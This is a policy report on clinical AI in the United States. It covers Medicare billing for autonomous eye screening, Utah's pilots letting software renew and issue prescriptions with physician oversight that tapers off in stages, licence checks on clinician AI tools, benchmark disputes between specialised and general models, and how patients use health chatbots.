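In 2026 Medicare pays most clinicians about $33.40 per relative value unit. The split between assistive, augmentative and autonomous software matters because the number of units depends partly on the doctor's work. Payment for assistive software can include a doctor's work in interpreting the result, while autonomous software may leave no such work to pay for.

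Retinal photographs show the difference clearly, because CPT has three codes for screening that differ in who reads the pictures.

| Code | Who analyses the photographs | Payment for a physician's work |
|---|---|---|
| 92227 | Clinical staff at another site | No |
| 92228 | A physician or other qualified professional at another site | Yes |
| 92229 | Autonomous software in the clinic | No |

IDx-DR, the eye program, is billed under code 92229, which took effect in 2021. At first Medicare let its regional contractors set the price. It set a national rate for 2022, but its method could not properly account for the cost of software, so it used the value of a code for modifying contact lenses. The rate is now roughly $40. IDx-DR's maker also took out malpractice insurance to cover the program's diagnoses, which is consistent with the AMA's position on developers' liability.

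At $40 per screening, a clinic's decision to offer the service depends largely on how many patients it screens. Suppose the camera and software cost $12,000 a year and each screening takes $10 of staff time. The clinic keeps $30 per patient and breaks even at 400 patients a year. If Medicare cut the rate to $34, it would need 500. A big practice might hardly notice, but a small rural clinic, whose patients may live furthest from an eye specialist, could stop offering the service.

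A billing code does not guarantee adoption. In *NEJM AI* in 2023, Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford counted AI procedures in a very large database of US insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023. They found about 15,000 claims for diabetic eye screening, more than for any other AI procedure except one that assesses coronary arteries. For comparison, roughly 38 million Americans have diabetes. To offer the screening, clinics also need space for the camera, staff to use it and somewhere to refer patients who test positive.

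Payment rules can enforce physician control more directly than any AMA policy. Medicare generally pays for a diagnostic test only if the practitioner treating the patient ordered it. This is close to the AMA's demand for direction by a treating physician, although nurse practitioners can also qualify. If a billing code requires a doctor's interpretation, a doctor who knowingly bills for an interpretation that only the software performed may be making a false claim to the government. The penalty can be three times the government's loss plus a fine for each claim, but prosecutors would have to prove that nobody had read the image.

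These rules also give physicians a financial interest in how the panel classifies a tool, because reclassifying software from assistive to autonomous can take away a doctor's fee, whether or not the doctor was catching errors. But the incentive doesn't always favour human review. A primary care clinic that never employed an eye specialist can earn new income from billing code 92229.

### What payment rules can't reach

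Much of the AI that doctors use has no separate billing code. Hospitals buy note-drafting assistants from their own budgets, hoping to save doctors' time or document visits more fully, and no insurer asks whether the doctor read the draft. Medicare usually pays a fixed amount for a hospital stay, so the hospital receives no separate payment for using a sepsis alert.

Paying for results would weaken the codes' influence further. Medicare's ten-year ACCESS experiment, announced in December 2025, offers organisations recurring payments for using technology to manage conditions such as high blood pressure. Full payment depends on patients' results. Each organisation must have a physician as clinical director, but a physician doesn't have to approve each output for the organisation to be paid. An organisation could therefore earn more by automating more of the work, as long as its patients' blood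 pressure stayed under control.

Insurers have no say over a chatbot that a patient pays for by subscription and little over a free one funded by advertising, although advertising can influence care. Practice Fusion, which gave doctors a free electronic record funded partly by advertising, agreed in 2020 to pay $145 million to resolve federal investigations. It had taken money from an opioid maker to design alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe more opioids. Prosecutors could use the law against kickbacks because federal health programmes pay for prescriptions. That law would not normally apply if a chatbot steered a patient towards a supplement she bought with her own money.

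## AI that prescribes or diagnoses without prior approval

The eye-screening program IDx-DR is one of the longest-running American examples of software whose findings clinics act on without a clinician checking them. Utah has gone further in 2026, testing software that renews prescriptions and, from October, software that writes new ones. IDx-DR had to pass a trial before its maker could sell it, while the companies in Utah are gathering much of their evidence from paying customers.

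### Eye screening since 2018

IDx-DR checks only for diabetic damage to the retina that is more than mild. Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded its maker, and his colleagues published the decisive trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye damage at ten primary care sites, where clinic staff with a few hours' training photographed their retinas. An independent reading centre judged the same patients' eyes from more detailed images.

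The researchers decided beforehand that, to pass, the program had to find more than 85 per cent of the patients with disease and clear more than 82.5 per cent of those without it. Among the 819 patients with complete results, it found 173 of the 198 who had disease (87 per cent) and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't (90 per cent).

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. At those rates the program would correctly refer 87 patients, needlessly refer about 95, and miss 13. An eye specialist examines everyone who follows up a referral, so a needless one usually means no more than an extra appointment. But no physician checks the program's negative findings, so the roughly 820 patients it clears, including the 13 it missed, go unexamined until their next screening a year later. That is easier to accept for this disease than for most, because the damage usually develops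 slowly and many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye examination.

Physicians also decide who is suitable for screening. Under the FDA's conditions, clinics should not use the program on pregnant patients or on anyone with blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss. After a positive result, someone has to make sure the patient sees a specialist. In a 2024 trial in *Nature Communications*, Risa Wolf and colleagues offered autonomous screening during a clinic visit to patients aged 8 to 21, who are younger than the program's label allows. All of them had an eye examination within six months, compared with 22 per cent of those whom the clinic only referred to a specialist. Yet only 64 per cent of those with an abnormal result saw a specialist afterwards.

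The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells the program as LumineticsCore, and the FDA has cleared rivals such as EyeArt and AEYE-DS. Stanford researchers' count of insurance claims suggests that few eligible patients were getting tests from any of these programs by mid-2023.

### What Utah waived

Utah's legislature created an AI office in 2024 that can suspend particular rules for a company while the state tests that company's technology. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, early agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions. The third agreement was with Doctronic, whose free chatbot answers health questions and offers video visits with a doctor for $39.

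Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The state's licensing division promises not to treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice, as long as Doctronic follows the agreed procedures. It also promises not to discipline providers working for Doctronic who are named as the prescriber on renewals that the AI authorises, even if they have had no contact with the patient.

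That second promise covers almost exactly the arrangement that least fits the AMA's phrase "at the direction of the treating physician". A doctor lets prescriptions for strangers be issued under their name, and the state has agreed in advance not to object.

Injured patients keep their right to sue. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more, and either the AI office or Doctronic can end it at any time for any reason. Utah could waive only its own rules, and federal drug law still requires a licensed practitioner's order. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on federal officials continuing not to intervene.

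### Which drugs, and which patients

A patient who wants a renewal from Doctronic first proves her identity and photographs the label on her pill bottle. The software compares the label with records from Surescripts, a network that tracks prescriptions, and asks whether the drug is working, what side effects she has had, and what else she takes. If her answers fit the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the records conflict, it passes the case to one of Doctronic's physicians. She can also ask for a physician. The agreement doesn't require anyone to consult the doctor who first prescribed the drug.

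The list contains about 190 common medicines, including pills for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software can't start a drug or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) describes the list as excluding controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the list includes metformin and statins, and the same memo mentions kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as information the software might lack.

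Nolla Health's pilot covers far fewer treatments but gives the software a harder decision. It is open only to people with mild-to-moderate acne, as TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) reports. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so it cannot prescribe pills such as isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects.

Nolla's pilot gives AI more authority than Doctronic's, because its software makes the first decision instead of repeating one that a clinician has already made. If it mistook rosacea for acne, for example, there would be no earlier prescription to show the error. Doctronic's pilot is probably riskier, though, because a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause fatal bleeding, while the wrong acne cream will usually do no worse than irritate the skin.

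### How quickly prior approval ends

Both pilots loosen oversight in three stages. At Doctronic, a physician approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after the software has issued it, and from then on they review 5 to 10 per cent each month. Nolla's physicians approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients, review them after they are issued for patients 101 to 500, and then check a weekly sample, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

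The table shows what these stages would mean if each service issued 10,000 prescriptions, one per patient.

| Physician's role | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each one before issue | 250 (2.5%) | 100 (1%) |
| Reviews each one afterwards | 1,000 (10%) | 400 (4%) |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | 8,750 (87.5%) | 9,500 (95%) |

These pilots require prior approval only in an initial test stage, and 99 per cent of Nolla's prescriptions would go out without it. The figures for Doctronic exclude the many cases that its software passes to a physician. They also depend on how the state counts renewals. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, describes the first stage as 250 renewals in each class of drug. With about nine classes on the list, that would mean more than 2,000 prior approvals.

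The early stages also include too few cases to rule out rare errors. If reviewers find no serious error in *n* cases, they can be about 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. After 250 clean cases, the rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, or 120 patients in 10,000. After Nolla's first 100, it could be as high as 3 per cent. The real rates may well be far lower, but reviewers couldn't establish that from the first stage alone.

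Doctronic's agreement also sets no numerical pass mark. It lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, and the state must be satisfied before the next stage begins. The eye program's developers, by contrast, had to name their targets before they saw the results.

### Who holds which power

The four tests of clinician control give different answers as Doctronic's pilot moves through its stages.

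| Power | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who may use the tool | State sets the drug list, patients choose the service | Same | Same |
| Approving the output | Company physician | No physician, unless a case escalates | Same |
| Stopping or overriding it | Physician can reject any renewal | Pharmacist can refer a renewal to a physician, who otherwise sees it only after issue | Same, but physicians see only a sample afterwards |
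| Answering for harm | Company, and probably the physician who approved | Company, with the named prescriber's liability untested | Same |

After the first stage, physicians lose the power to approve and most of their power to override. They never control access, and only the state or the company can shut the service down. Nolla's stages follow the same pattern.

After the first stage, a pharmacist is the only clinician who routinely handles each renewal before the patient gets the drug. Doctronic must label AI renewals so that pharmacists can recognise them. The pharmacist's check is a real safeguard, since pharmacists are trained to catch dangerous doses and interactions. But they may not know why the patient takes the drug or whether it still works, and under the AMA's 2024 policy a pharmacist does not count as a qualified human.

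The fourth test has changed since the pilots began. Doctronic says it carries malpractice insurance for its AI (Marketplace, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026), although its agreement with the state does not require it. Under AMA policy, developers of autonomous systems should carry such insurance. Yet Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy called for Doctronic to delete the disclaimer and lift the cap for renewals.

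The state seems to have learned from this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm from its AI's output and requires it to submit its terms for review before launch. The newer agreement is weaker on advertising. Doctronic may not use patients' data for advertising, but Nolla may promote products to people using its AI, provided it labels the advertisements and discloses any sponsor.

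### Results so far

Doctronic sends the state a monthly report on how many renewals its AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm it learns of. These reports can miss harm, because a patient who has a bleed two months later may never connect it with the renewal, and the hospital that treats her has no duty to tell Doctronic.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

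In May, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a physician, TechTarget reports. Reviewing physicians agreed with its recommendations 91 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent after a second review, according to *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026).

Those are good figures for a cautious system, and the 28 per cent shows that the software often escalates cases. But if physicians would still dispute 3 per cent of decisions in the third stage, 8,750 renewals would include about 260 such cases. A sample of 5 to 10 per cent would pick up only 13 to 26 of them, which is probably enough to notice a pattern but too late to help most of the patients affected.

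Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and reports that the state has begun an independent review. Physicians asked to approve a recommendation may also be drawn towards it, as the experiments on automation bias show. Agreement with physicians measures whether the AI acts like a doctor, not whether patients who renew this way stay healthier than those who wait for an appointment.

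### The board's objections and the state's reply

Members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. In the April letter calling for the pilot's suspension, they argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, since dose, side effects and other drugs may have changed. Without reassessment, they wrote, patients "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

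State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they reminded the 11 signatories that the board's role was advisory and said that several medical professionals had vetted the plan. Their main argument was that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. Doctronic made the same point in a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*. Physicians were reviewing every renewal in April, but the argument applies only to that stage, and the pilot is meant to move beyond it. The American College of Physicians addressed the later stages, objecting to any plan for AI to approve renewals without a physician's review at the time.

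The state makes a better defence in its May memo, pointing out that many renewals already get little attention because a covering doctor works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking a prescriber. Holding Doctronic to the board's ideal of reassessment would set a stricter standard for software than the state sets for doctors and pharmacists.

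But the office also concedes the critics' strongest point, that Doctronic's software can't make up for missing records by examining the patient, as a doctor in an emergency department can. Missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

It considered requiring access to each patient's health record, or a free telehealth visit, before any renewal. It decided instead that Doctronic should recommend both but let patients decline, partly because an estimated 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Many of them would also lack the treating physician who must direct the tool under the AMA's condition.

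The companies have an obvious advantage on price. A Doctronic renewal costs $4, about a tenth of the price of its own video visit, and Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. Doctronic also says in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The state cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. That estimate is little help in judging the pilot, since people stop taking pills for many reasons, including side effects and price, and only some stop because a prescription expired. The emergency refill also weakens the access argument a little, because it already gives many patients a month to find a prescriber.

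The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objected to the pilot in *The Salt Lake Tribune*. Henry quotes him as writing that physicians must trust that such systems "have been rigorously evaluated before they are integrated into patient care". Utah is doing much of the evaluation during care, so his criticism of the timing is fair. It applies less to the first stage, when a physician could still stop a bad renewal.

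The licensing board did not get the suspension it wanted, but it seems to have influenced the rules. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a physician at about 90 days, and have a physician's review twice a year after that. For those patients, the state would replace approval of each prescription with regular visits. This may be more useful oversight, because a physician who sees the patient can learn things that aren't in the refill request.

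### Other trials

Utah has kept adding pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three new ones in October: Nolla's, another for refills, and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. The new refill service comes from August AI and covers chronic disease. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, also names a pilot by Legion and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined. Other states could follow, since Arizona and Texas have similar AI testing programmes and Wyoming was preparing one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

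The federal health research agency ARPA-H announced the ADVOCATE programme in January 2026. It aims to develop FDA-authorised AI agents that help manage heart disease around the clock, and a second AI system to supervise them. If the second system works, software would take over some of the checking that Utah leaves to physicians who read samples.

European regulators have mostly let AI act alone when it finds nothing wrong. ChestLink, which received European approval in 2022, reports chest X-rays by itself only when it classifies them as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to radiologists. In 2025 England's health technology adviser, NICE, conditionally recommended DERM, which assesses suspicious skin lesions and can clear harmless ones without a dermatologist. These tools save specialists much routine work, but, as with the eye program, their most dangerous errors occur in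 patients whom no specialist then examines.

### Whether evidence can replace direction

The AMA's October 2026 framework for agentic AI would apply to tools such as Utah's. Bruce reports that, besides the principle that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, the framework sets out four questions to guide decisions about liability and licensure. *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions* (Gleeson, 2026) also covers the framework.

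The principle, read by itself, would relax the June 2026 demand for a treating physician's direction once a tool had good enough results. The Utah companies would welcome this reading, since their three stages are a way of earning authority.

It could also mean that evidence determines how closely a physician must check the tool, while a treating physician remains in charge of its use. A doctor might approve every renewal at first, then review only a sample as results came in, and could take back full control at any time. The framework would then meet the June conditions, which did not require approval of each output.

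The second reading is safer. AMA policy comes from the House of Delegates, and a framework can't repeal what the House adopted four months earlier. In November, after the framework appeared, delegates also ruled out licensing AI as a physician. Still, the word "earn" will be hard to defend if no result could be good enough. If Doctronic's later stages show fewer harmful renewals than ordinary practice, the AMA would have to explain what a treating physician's direction adds for a patient on a stable dose of blood-pressure medicine.

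IDx-DR already nearly meets both demands. It passed a trial with targets set in advance, and a clinician who is responsible for the patient orders the test. Doctronic's pilot would fall short of the June conditions even with perfect results, because the patient chooses the service and its physicians don't otherwise treat her. A health system such as Intermountain could solve this problem without changing the software by having its doctors order AI renewals for their own patients under standing orders with clear stopping points.

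## Restricting specialised tools to verified clinicians

Federal device rules limit who can order IDx-DR, the eye-screening program. For most AI tools that answer clinicians' questions, the developer decides who gets access, usually by asking users to prove their profession when they register. This keeps many patients out, but it doesn't give clinicians control. A patient who can't register may also get a similar answer from a general-purpose chatbot.

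### What a user has to prove

OpenEvidence is an AI tool that answers clinical questions in ordinary language and lists its sources. In *OpenEvidence*, a review for medical librarians, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) explain that the tool is free to health professionals and students in the United States and Canada because advertising pays for it. American clinicians usually register with their national provider identifier (NPI), which they also use for billing. Others can send proof such as board certification, and everyone must attest that they are licensed professionals. According to the CU Anschutz library, medical students enter their school and graduation date.

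An NPI is weak proof of identity because a patient could look up her own doctor's number in a minute. DrFirst's *NPI Registry and e-prescribing* describes the registry as a free public directory that includes each provider's name, practice address and specialty. In terms dated May 2025 and since revised, OpenEvidence (2025) said only that it "may attempt to verify" what users enter, though its actual checks may be stricter.

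People who don't register can still get some answers. Martyniuk and McNeil found in 2026 that unverified users could ask a limited number of questions a week on the website but couldn't use the app or get the longer research reports. A librarian without an NPI got two searches a day in 2024, according to Mount Sinai's *OpenEvidence as Learning Tool*. According to Mayo Clinic Library's *Does the Library subscribe to Open Evidence?*, users can't search at all without an account, so the limit has probably changed. The 2025 terms also warned any "consumer who chooses to access the professional-level information" not to treat it as medical advice.

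OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* sets stricter checks for its professional product, requiring both an NPI and a licence that an outside company can verify. The product is free for American physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. It adds a medical literature search with citations, ready-made prompts for clinical tasks and continuing education credit. A patient who fails the check can still use ordinary ChatGPT.

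Other companies set different rules for access. Doximity, a network for health professionals that also offers AI tools, blocks unverified accounts from all its features. UpToDate (2025), a medical reference service, has separate terms for users who are not professionals.

Hospitals can also open accounts for their staff, mainly for privacy reasons. Federal law generally requires a contract, called a business associate agreement, before a company handles identifiable patient information for a hospital. OpenEvidence lets individual clinicians accept one, but MaineHealth's *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence* warns staff that such agreements do not cover the health system's data. Clinicians often start using a tool before their hospital has any contract for it. According to Lohr (2026), in *Have a thorny medical question?*, a third of Mount Sinai's 9,000 doctors already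 used OpenEvidence regularly when its executives met the company in 2025.

In December 2026, OpenEvidence offered every US health system and practice a free version with an institution-wide agreement and a link to patients' records (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). OpenAI's equivalent, ChatGPT for Healthcare, is for administrators and researchers as well as clinicians. With institutional accounts like these, the hospital decides who may log in, and users may not need a professional licence.

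### Who sets the limit

No American law appears to require developers to check that the users of a question-answering tool are clinicians. The AMA's main AI policies focus on how clinicians use tools, not on who can open an account. The nearest legal requirements are the Illinois therapy act and laws in Nevada and Utah, which also ban or strictly regulate therapy by chatbot, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. Those laws regulate the service a client receives and don't require a licence check at log-in.

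Developers have their own reasons to keep patients out. Decision-support software is exempt from federal device rules only if it is for health care professionals, so a company that opened its tool to patients could face FDA regulation. Having a doctor between the software and the patient may also help the developer in court, as it did in the Alabama heart-screening case. OpenEvidence's 2025 terms made users "solely responsible" for evaluating its answers, and OpenAI disclaims liability in its *Healthcare Addendum* for any advice or treatment a patient receives. Drug advertisers presumably pay more to reach people who can prescribe.

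The developer, OpenEvidence, also enforces the limit. It reserved the right to suspend accounts and restrict access by person or by country. It left the United Kingdom and the European Union on 28 April 2026, citing uncertainty over AI regulation, according to *OpenEvidence Alternatives Europe 2026* (2026) by Vera Health, a competitor. Another competitor, iatroX, checked the terms in November and found both still excluded (*OpenEvidence outside the US*, 2026). A consultant in London therefore can't use the tool, even though a medical student in Toronto can.

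Under separate terms for developers, OpenEvidence also lets businesses build its service into their own apps and offer those apps to end users. In practice, those businesses may then decide who sees the answers.

### Specialised tools against general models

A licence check protects little if an unrestricted chatbot answers the same questions equally well. Two small tests from 2025 that compared such tools had different results. In *Battle of the Bots*, researchers asked 15 AI tools 126 questions about bone and joint infections. OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot did best, with ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro close behind. But *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o and OpenEvidence for Structural Heart Disease Support* found that ChatGPT-4o was 2.5 times as likely as OpenEvidence to give a fully accurate answer about treatments for the heart's tricuspid valve, with a plausible range from almost no difference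 to about six times as likely.

Two larger studies in June 2026 also reached opposite conclusions. In *Nature Medicine*, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general models on licensing-exam questions from MedQA, realistic health conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench, and 100 questions based on physicians' real queries. The general models outperformed the specialised tools on all three, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

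In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. The physicians did not know which system had produced each answer. OpenEvidence came first on all five measures, including accuracy and source quality.

OpenAI also tested ChatGPT for Clinicians, which ran on GPT-5.4, against ordinary GPT-5.4 and other models. The test was HealthBench Professional, 525 cases in which a model must answer a clinician (*InclusionMed* (2026)). In the table below, the HealthBench Professional scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the NYU scores from EMARKETER, and the results on OpenEvidence users' questions from Feng and colleagues.

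| Test | Specialised tools | General models | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA exam questions | OpenEvidence 89.6%, UpToDate 88.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 97.4%; GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also above OpenEvidence | NYU Langone researchers |
| HealthBench | OpenEvidence 62.6%, UpToDate 61.3% | GPT-5.2 88.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 77.0% | NYU Langone researchers |
| OpenEvidence users' questions (accuracy: wins minus losses) | OpenEvidence +24.7 points | Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1, GPT-5.5 −21.1 | University researchers, with OpenEvidence conducting the survey and paying the physicians |
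| HealthBench Professional | ChatGPT for Clinicians 59.0 | GPT-5.4 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 | OpenAI |

The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues point out that the NYU team took its physicians' questions from an institution's version of ChatGPT, while they took theirs from OpenEvidence. Doctors may well send each tool the kind of question it handles best.

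Both studies have other weaknesses. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that AI models graded the first two NYU tests and that peer reviewers warned the general models might have learned the answers in training. Twelve physicians rated the answers to the 100 real questions, and two outside experts considered this part the most convincing. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had sought its software for a competing product and been turned down. Oermann stands by the study and says the researchers disclosed their relevant interests.

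In the study by Feng and colleagues, OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 completed the evaluation. About half of those 149 had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those who did not. The lead also looks less decisive in the individual comparisons. Physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45 per cent of pairs, less accurate in about 15 per cent, and saw no difference in the other 40 per cent. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

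The most useful comparison for judging a licence check is between ChatGPT for Clinicians and GPT-5.4, because both use the same model. The professional version scored 11 points higher on HealthBench Professional, so the search tools and instructions around a model seem to matter. Special medical training may matter less, since *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of 38 models, found that general-purpose models consistently outperformed specialised medical ones. But OpenAI built HealthBench Professional and ran its own models on it. According to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership), OpenAI also made the test unusually hard, with about a third of the examples coming from physicians trying to expose weaknesses.

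All of these scores are out of date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced every general model in the table. In September 2026, OpenEvidence introduced three new models, and another of its models, Darwin, scored 100 per cent on MedQA (Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). MedQA cannot be used to rank products that answer every question correctly.

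The tests also leave out much of what clinicians use these products for. Feng and colleagues excluded follow-up questions and any questions that might identify a patient. Yet OpenEvidence reports that six months after it linked its tool to Cedars-Sinai's system, more than 60 per cent of queries there drew on the patient's record. A newer test, PhysicianBench, comes closer to this work, with 100 cases in which an AI agent must carry out tasks in electronic records.

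Scores for correct answers also don't measure whether a busy doctor could check an answer against its sources. OpenEvidence's largest lead over the general models was on source quality, at 39 points. But its sources are not stable. When Martyniuk and McNeil asked it for a detailed report on cervical screening twice, a month apart, the first report had 13 references and the second had 23.

None of the comparisons measured whether patients did better. Adam Rodman, the Beth Israel Deaconess physician, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. He evidently regards the two as complements, and patients can already use the general model he chooses for harder questions.

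### What a chatbot can't replace

Besides providing knowledge, some clinical tools depend on equipment, a connection to the hospital or a legal power, none of which a general-purpose chatbot can easily supply.

| Function | Can a general-purpose chatbot replace it? | What limits access |
|---|---|---|
| Answering clinical questions | Largely | The developer's sign-up check |
| Drafting letters and patient handouts | Largely | The developer's sign-up check or a hospital account |
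| Summarising a hospital record | Partly, if someone supplies the record | Hospital log-in and privacy contract |
| Reading scans with a cleared device | Not without similar testing and FDA permission | Federal limits on sale |
| Ordering tests and treatment in hospital | No | Hospital log-in and the clinician's privileges |
| Prescribing | No | State licence and the pharmacist |

A general model might be able to describe a photograph of a retina, but the woman with diabetes would still need a suitable camera. If her clinic used the general model, it also couldn't rely on the trial that tested IDx-DR's accuracy, the FDA's permission to market IDx-DR for screening or the billing code for autonomous eye screening.

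A chatbot needs legal authority to prescribe, however well it chooses drugs. Doctronic's software could renew prescriptions because Utah had waived some of its rules, not because the software was better at medicine than other chatbots. Federal rules are especially strict for electronic prescriptions of controlled drugs. The prescriber must prove her identity and then sign each prescription with two separate credentials, such as a password and a device that generates codes. This is a far better check than typing in a number from a public directory.

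A company that only sells answers can't keep medical knowledge under clinicians' control by checking licences, because its competitors give similar answers to everyone. Restricting access therefore works best where the tool does something the patient can't do alone.

### Whether patients should be let in

One argument for restriction is that doctors are trained to know which questions to ask. Laypeople "don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model", the Oxford researcher Andrew Bean said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). An answer written for professionals may also leave out what clinicians know but patients don't, such as when a patient's kidneys are too weak for the usual dose of a drug. Clinicians can examine the patient before acting, and a medical board can discipline those who act carelessly.

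However, clinicians don't always ask about subjects they trained in. A federally funded study in *JAMA* examined how 950,000 American clinicians used OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that they often asked about treatment outside their specialty. A French-language commentary, *OpenEvidence* (2026), puts the share of such questions at 35 to 88 per cent, depending on the specialty, and notes that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

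It is sensible for doctors to look things up outside their field, but those are the answers they are least able to check. The AMA expects a qualified human to have the expertise to judge a particular answer, whereas OpenEvidence and OpenAI verify a user's profession but not that expertise. Both also admit nurse practitioners and pharmacists, whom the AMA's definition excludes.

The case against restriction is that patients will ask an AI anyway. If OpenEvidence has better sources than general chatbots, restricting it leaves patients, who are least able to spot a bad answer, with the weaker sources. Restriction also keeps out people who could evaluate the tool. Medical librarians, who advise clinicians on which references to trust, do not get access, according to UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*.

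Patients given the doctors' version unchanged would still not know what to tell it, which is the problem Bean describes. A version for patients could use and show the same journal sources, but it would have to ask about symptoms, other medicines and kidney disease before answering, and say plainly when someone needs an examination. Its developer would risk FDA regulation and lose the protection of having a doctor between the tool and the patient, which may explain why a company would rather check licences.

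## Health chatbots that patients use without a clinician

Patients who can't register for doctors' tools can still use general-purpose chatbots, and about a third of American adults now ask chatbots about their health. With no clinician involved, they depend mostly on the chatbot's quality and on consumer laws, few of which were written with medical advice in mind.

### How many people ask, and what they do next

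In June 2026, 34 per cent of 3,488 US adults said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. In a poll that ended in early March, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 32 per cent had done so in the past year. About 29 per cent had asked about physical health and 16 per cent about mental health. Use is rising fast. In a later poll, KFF (2026) found that 29 per cent of adults asked AI about health at least monthly, up from 17 per cent two years earlier. OpenAI says in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 300 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health questions each week, up from 230 million in January.

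For most of these people the chatbot is an extra source. In KFF's March poll, 80 per cent of adults had also got health information from a professional in the past year, and YouGov found that only 8 per cent of Americans turn to AI first. Pew's respondents mostly used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms (25 per cent of all adults), to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis (22 per cent) or to understand laboratory results (20 per cent). Another 15 per cent used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is the most dangerous use because a wrong answer can keep patients from seeing the doctor who would have corrected it.

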